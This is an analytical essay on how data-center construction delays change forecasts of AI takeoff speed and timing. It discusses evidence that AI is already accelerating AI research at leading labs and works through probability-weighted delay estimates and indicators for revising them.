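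Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that it would run mostly on chips already in place. Suppose every site due just before takeoff is three months late, leaving developers with a fifth less compute. With the middle values in Kwa's model, research output would fall by about 15 percent, which would add roughly two months to a one-year takeoff. Developers could more than replace the lost compute by serving fewer customers. OpenAI could nearly double its research compute, without new buildings, by diverting the half of its compute that serves users. It would lose most of its revenue, but a company that believed superintelligence was months away might accept that. AI researchers could also favor ideas that need less testing.

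A delay could instead make takeoff start later but run faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, suspects that if automation takes longer to arrive, takeoff will be extremely fast because so much compute will have accumulated by then. The first methods to succeed would probably also waste compute, leaving AI plenty of easy ways to make them more efficient.

The effect of construction delays on takeoff speed depends on what accumulates during the delay. The table assumes that takeoff begins at a fixed level of effective compute, and that in a normal year chips grow 2.6-fold and algorithms improve 3.5-fold.

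| What is six months late | Start of takeoff | Chips at the start, compared with plan | Algorithms at the start, compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers only | 2.6 months late | 24% fewer | 31% more efficient |
| Algorithms only | 3.4 months late | 31% more | 24% less efficient |
| Data centers and algorithms | 6 months late | Same | Same |

The chip buildup Kokotajlo describes happens when progress in algorithms is late. Late data centers instead leave developers with fewer working chips, so any buildup is in algorithms. That buildup would be smaller than the table shows, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. A general construction delay would therefore probably fall between the table's first and last rows, with takeoff starting a few months late on slightly fewer chips than planned.

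Chips that companies have bought but can't yet power are an exception. If chips took six months to go from sale to use in mid-2026, powering every chip already sold would have raised the world's running compute by about 55 percent. A backlog of that size would help during takeoff, but it is small compared with what AI would have to gain from better algorithms. Buyers would probably stop ordering chips before the backlog got much larger.

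In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have an even faster feedback ratio than the project's old model, compared with 17 percent overall. Some of the same assumptions, such as how quickly AI's skills improve, produce both the early dates and the fast takeoffs. A construction delay, such as a late substation, changes the date without changing those assumptions, so the correlation isn't evidence that delays make takeoff slower.

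Delays of a few months should barely change estimates of takeoff speed. A slowdown lasting years should change them more, mainly by making slow takeoffs even slower.

### Construction after AI automates research

Construction would limit the next stage more strongly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, slower feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, the money pays for more chips, and the chips make AI better. Each cycle requires construction, and an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. AI could also become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as quickly at the wider range of work the economy needs. A fast software takeoff could therefore come years before a large industrial expansion.

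AI might shorten that wait. In the hypothetical schedule described earlier, a site opens in month 36 because its transformers arrive in month 34. If AI completed every grid study, permit and equipment specification instantly, the transformers would still take 30 months to make and deliver, and the site would open in month 32, only four months sooner. This suggests that faster construction also requires more factory capacity, and workers or robots to install the equipment.

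Typical lead times are still well above the physical minimum, as xAI showed when it finished its first Memphis site in 122 days. Capable AI could redesign sites to avoid scarce parts, find unused equipment and coordinate suppliers better than people do. Lifland expects that automating chip research, chip production and the wider economy could make a substantial difference within about a year, despite the longer lead times. This is one reason he puts the odds of a takeoff under three years higher than the model's estimate. His expectation seems plausible for design and scheduling but optimistic for new factories, and local permits may depend more on politics than on engineering.

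### Whether research has already sped up

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

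The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The result covers only well-specified tasks, where AI can easily check its own work.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

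Cotra reasons that if the doubling is real, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because progress comes from both algorithms and training compute. If experiments and labor contribute equally to better algorithms, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra's estimate of about tenfold also allows for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

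Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, takeoff would run almost entirely on sites that are already open or nearly finished, and delays to sites due in 2028 would hardly matter. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed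 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

By late November the company's public message had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remark is weaker evidence than the October report because it included no measurements. He could also have been referring to the same partial automation, or to progress since Argon.

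Both companies' results could be right. AI may help more at Anthropic, or the benefit may show up in benchmark scores before it speeds up the whole research process. Most likely, AI has substantially accelerated research at one leading developer, by a factor of perhaps 1.4 to 2, and others are behind or have measured it less well.

Neither result shows what would happen if hardware stopped growing. Anthropic's compute grew rapidly throughout the period METR studied, and the added research compute may explain much of the gain, as Tadepalli argues. Compute also plays a large role in Google's account of Argon. The 2026 evidence is therefore clearer for an earlier start to takeoff than for a takeoff that no longer needs new data centers.

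## Adjusting a forecast for delays, worked through

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some capability in December 2028, 24 months away, and then learns that data centers are opening late. Whether the forecaster should change the date depends on how they estimated it.

### What the baseline already contains

A forecast that extends a past trend, such as the growth of time horizons, already includes past delays, because developers achieved that trend with the compute they had. If leading sites keep opening about four months late, the forecast needs no adjustment for delays. If they start opening eight months late, it needs adjusting only for the extra four months.

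A forecast built from announced opening dates assumes every site opens on time, so it needs the full correction. The table shows how much to delay the compute in each forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Sites stay four months late | Sites become eight months late |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | Nothing | 4 months |
| Announced dates | 4 months | 8 months |
| Announced dates, already moved back four months | Nothing | 4 months |

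Many forecasts use announced sites for the next two years and a past growth rate after that. Only the first two years need correcting for the usual delay, but the correction also lowers the forecast for later years because growth continues from a lower level.

The forecaster in this example used announced dates, which imply that the developer's compute will triple each year.

### Three cases

In the mildest case, half the developer's compute comes from large campuses that open four months late, and the other half arrives on time. At threefold growth, the late half stays 31 percent smaller than planned, so the total is about 15 percent smaller. Making up that shortfall takes 1.8 months of growth, so the capability arrives about two months late, or less if the developer rents replacement chips.

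The other two cases are slowdowns. If capability grows in proportion to compute growth, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues, a fall from threefold to 2.5-fold growth stretches the 24 months to

24 × ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 28.8 months,

a delay of about five months. A fall to twofold growth stretches them to 38 months, a delay of 14. Both figures assume that the slowdown starts immediately and lasts. If growth fell to twofold only in December 2027, the delay would be seven months, because only the second year would stretch.

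Now suppose the forecaster gives the slip a probability of 50 percent, the fall to 2.5-fold growth 35 percent, and the fall to twofold growth 15 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. The average delay is

0.50 × 2 + 0.35 × 4.8 + 0.15 × 14 ≈ 4.8 months,

which moves the expected date from December 2028 to about May 2029. The single most likely outcome is still a two-month delay, to February 2029, and there is roughly a one-in-seven chance of waiting until 2030. A forecaster who publishes only the average hides that range.

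The least likely case contributes the most to the average, 2.1 of the 4.8 months. Raising its probability from 15 to 25 percent, and lowering the slip's by the same 10 points, adds 1.2 months. Lengthening the slip from four months to five adds only about 0.2 months. Studying whether compute growth is slowing is therefore more useful than working out exactly how late each campus will be.

The three probabilities add up to 100 percent, which leaves no chance that everything goes to plan. If the forecaster gives that outcome a 40 percent chance and reduces the other three probabilities in proportion, the average falls to 2.9 months.

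### If compute drives only part of progress

The calculation so far treats compute as the only source of progress. If compute accounts for 60 percent and the rest continues at its old pace, a fall to twofold growth stretches the wait to

24 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3) ≈ 30.8 months,

so the delay is about seven months instead of 14.

| Share of progress due to compute | Slip | Growth falls to 2.5-fold | Growth falls to twofold | Weighted average |
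|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 months | 4.8 | 14.0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The 90 percent row matches the appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. The 60 percent row is close to the result when AI also multiplies research labor tenfold in a year. The share includes compute for experiments. The delays will be longer than the table shows if each increase in compute helps less than the last.

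### Mistakes that change the answer

Forecasters can count a delay twice even with the right baseline, for instance by adding a transformer delay to a permit delay that overlaps it. A forecaster who has already lowered the growth rate because delays are lengthening shouldn't also add those delays as a slip.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. The white paper announced in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) cites Sightline Climate for its claim about 2026, so it isn't independent support for Sightline's forecast that up to half of the capacity due that year would be late.

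Another mistake is to treat announced capacity as planned capacity, which is capacity that a developer has the land, power and permits to build by a given date. The white paper *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) compares expected and delivered capacity in four sets of market data, mostly for 2024. Between 38 and 70 percent of the expected capacity was delivered.

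Those percentages are a poor guide to how much to discount an announcement. The lowest, for Asia-Pacific, is one year's openings divided by a sixth of the growth a property firm projected through 2030, but more of that growth would probably come in the later years. One of the European figures compares nine months of deliveries with a full year's forecast.

Data center developers in Australia have requested 44 gigawatts of grid connections, nearly as much power as the world's data centers consumed on average in 2024. Oxford Economics finds that projects unlikely to go ahead account for almost 90 percent of the gap between those requests and the power that data centers will eventually draw. A forecaster should remove such projects first and apply a delay only to the rest.

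Confusing IT power with facility power can make a forecaster see a delay or an expansion that didn't happen. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) and *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) appear to describe the same Ohio campus, but the first gives 10 gigawatts and the second gives about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity. Cooling and other overheads equal to 25 percent of IT power would account for the difference.

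Averages can also give small developers too much weight. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus opens three months late and ten 50-megawatt sites open a year late. The average project is 11 months late, but an AI developer that uses only the campus loses three months.

Atif Ansar, the white paper's lead author, also co-founded Foresight, which sells software for keeping construction on schedule. In Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* (2025), he says nine in ten data centers in his company's database are late, with an average overrun of 34 percent. That would add eight months to a two-year project. Colossus 2 was late by a similar proportion but lost only about three and a half months, because its schedule was so short. An eight-month adjustment would be too large for a developer that builds this fast.

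### Sites that are late together

A shared cause can delay many sites at once, so forecasters who assume that delays at different sites will cancel out may underestimate the chance that most are late. If ten equal sites each have an even chance of opening on time or eight months late, the average delay is four months. The chance that eight or more are late is about 5 percent if the sites are independent, but 50 percent if one shared cause determines whether all ten are late or all are on time.

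Real sites fall between these extremes. They buy transformers from the same factories and depend on the same grid operators. Ansar and colleagues add that one shortage can cause another: late transformers delay grid connections, so developers install generators, which need their own permits.

Elections can affect many sites at once too. Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026) reports that fears of slower construction wiped about $2.5 trillion off US stocks in one day. Texas had just elected a governor who campaigned for tighter scrutiny of data centers. The fall shows that investors saw a risk common to the whole industry, but it doesn't measure how many months the sites will lose.

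Shared causes leave the average delay unchanged but make a large delay more likely. They also make it harder to rent replacement compute, since other developers are short of compute at the same time. A forecaster who has treated sites as independent should therefore move some probability from the slip to the slowdowns.

### OpenAI's capacity in 2027

Two forecasts of OpenAI's capacity show how much definitions matter. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, projected in 2026 that OpenAI would have 2.2 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2027. OpenAI told investors it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range", according to Quartz (2026). If that means 12 gigawatts, closing the gap would take 22 months at the plan's implied growth rate of 2.5 times a year. Attributing the whole gap to construction delays would add those 22 months to the 24-month forecast, nearly doubling it.

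Much of the gap comes from what FutureSearch counts. Its total consists of the Abilene campus, the first phases of other Stargate sites and small contributions from abroad. It acknowledges that capacity hosted by Microsoft or CoreWeave might also belong in the total.

OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when only two buildings at Abilene were running. Those two need about 0.3 gigawatts, so about 1.6 gigawatts was elsewhere. Adding that to FutureSearch's figure of 2.2 gigawatts gives 3.8 gigawatts and cuts the gap to about 15 months. As a total for OpenAI, 2.2 gigawatts was probably out of date by late 2026, because the other six buildings at Abilene would have brought OpenAI to about 2.8 gigawatts unless it gave up capacity elsewhere.

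FutureSearch also seems to count from too late a date. It allows 19 months for sites that it says were announced in May 2026, and names Shackelford County as one of the fastest. But satellite images from early April already showed a building going up there.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Some of it depends on how much additional compute OpenAI rents, and some comes from disagreement about how fast sites will open. OpenAI's figure may also be optimistic, because it comes from a memo arguing that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic.

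| Figure for OpenAI | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 GW | Capacity in use at the end of 2025 |
| 2.2 GW | FutureSearch's forecast for the end of 2027, mainly Stargate sites |
| "Low double-digit" GW | OpenAI's plan for 2027 |
| 10 GW | US capacity under contract by April 2026 |
| 3.2 GW | Grid power for a Georgia project, due in stages from 2028 to 2032 |
| 30 GW | OpenAI's goal for 2030 |

The 10-gigawatt figure is especially easy to misread. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company as "ahead of schedule" because it had secured that much capacity three years early. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) clarifies that this capacity is under signed contracts. OpenAI could therefore meet the goal early even if every site opens late.

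### What other large projects can teach

Forecasters can also start from the record of similar projects instead of the details of one site. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls this reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum. Members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's expert about similar groups, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years to finish.

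The distribution also shows how much to add for a chosen level of certainty. For British rail projects, Flyvbjerg recommended adding 40 percent to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. The same method works for opening dates. In the six cases of leading AI sites already under construction, the dates slipped by one, two, three, four, four and at least six months. Adding three months would have given an even chance of meeting the date, and adding four would have covered five of the six cases.

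This record applies only to buildings already under construction. When a developer announces a date before it has power or permits, delays are longer and many projects are cancelled. Developers may also deliberately announce early dates to win customers or funding.

Flyvbjerg suggests the even-odds figure for investors with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. This offsetting works less well for AI data centers that are late for the same reason.

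Past projects are worth using even when forecasting something without precedent, such as a campus of several gigawatts, though they may be a poor guide to it. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reports that large technology projects tend to have bigger cost overruns when their managers see them as unique. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18 percent of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun among those projects is 447 percent. A forecast should therefore include an unlikely but severe case, as the example does with its fall to twofold growth.

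### When to revise the estimate

The signs below would justify a new estimate because they concern many sites or the growth rate itself, whereas one late building rarely would.

| Published indicator | What would justify a change | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's dates for individual sites | Several sites in a row slip by eight months instead of four | Lengthen the slip; if delays keep growing, make a slowdown more likely |
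| Capacity opened in 2027 | Close to 25 gigawatts instead of 43 | Make a slowdown more likely |
| Epoch AI's chip sales | Growth near twofold for several quarters, after sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin | Make twofold growth more likely |
| OpenAI's plan for 2027 | A formal cut | Lower OpenAI's compute, but not automatically the world's |
| Measured AI progress | No slowdown after compute growth has fallen | Lower the share of progress due to compute |

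The capacity figures come from a public disagreement between SemiAnalysis, which forecast 43 gigawatts, and the investor Brad Gerstner, who expected about 25. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defend the higher forecast. They count more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses that are in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, most with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If they are right about those campuses, Gerstner's figure leaves almost nothing for the hundreds of other sites they track.

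OpenAI had not cut its plan by early November. Radar Digital, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says executives began discussing their 2027 expectations the day after the midterm elections. Two days later, finance chief Sarah Friar said the expansion would go ahead.

Epoch AI's site pages give dates that anyone can compare over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents at Project Jupiter in the last quarter of 2028. In April, it had projected 4.6 million for the same quarter, so the site's permit problems had not changed its expected opening date. Forecasters should check that the dates refer to the same event. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power, and others when its computing clusters first come online.

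Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change the estimate. Suppose chip sales grow only twofold for several quarters. The forecaster judges that this would happen 10 percent of the time if sites had merely slipped, 30 percent if compute growth had fallen to 2.5-fold, and 60 percent if it had fallen to twofold. Multiplying these figures by the original probabilities of the three cases, then rescaling the results to total 100 percent, gives new probabilities of 20, 43 and 37 percent. This raises the average delay from 4.8 to 7.6 months.

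If data center openings then also fell short, the forecaster shouldn't repeat the calculation as though the two shortfalls were unrelated. Buyers may have ordered fewer chips because they expected the buildings to be late.
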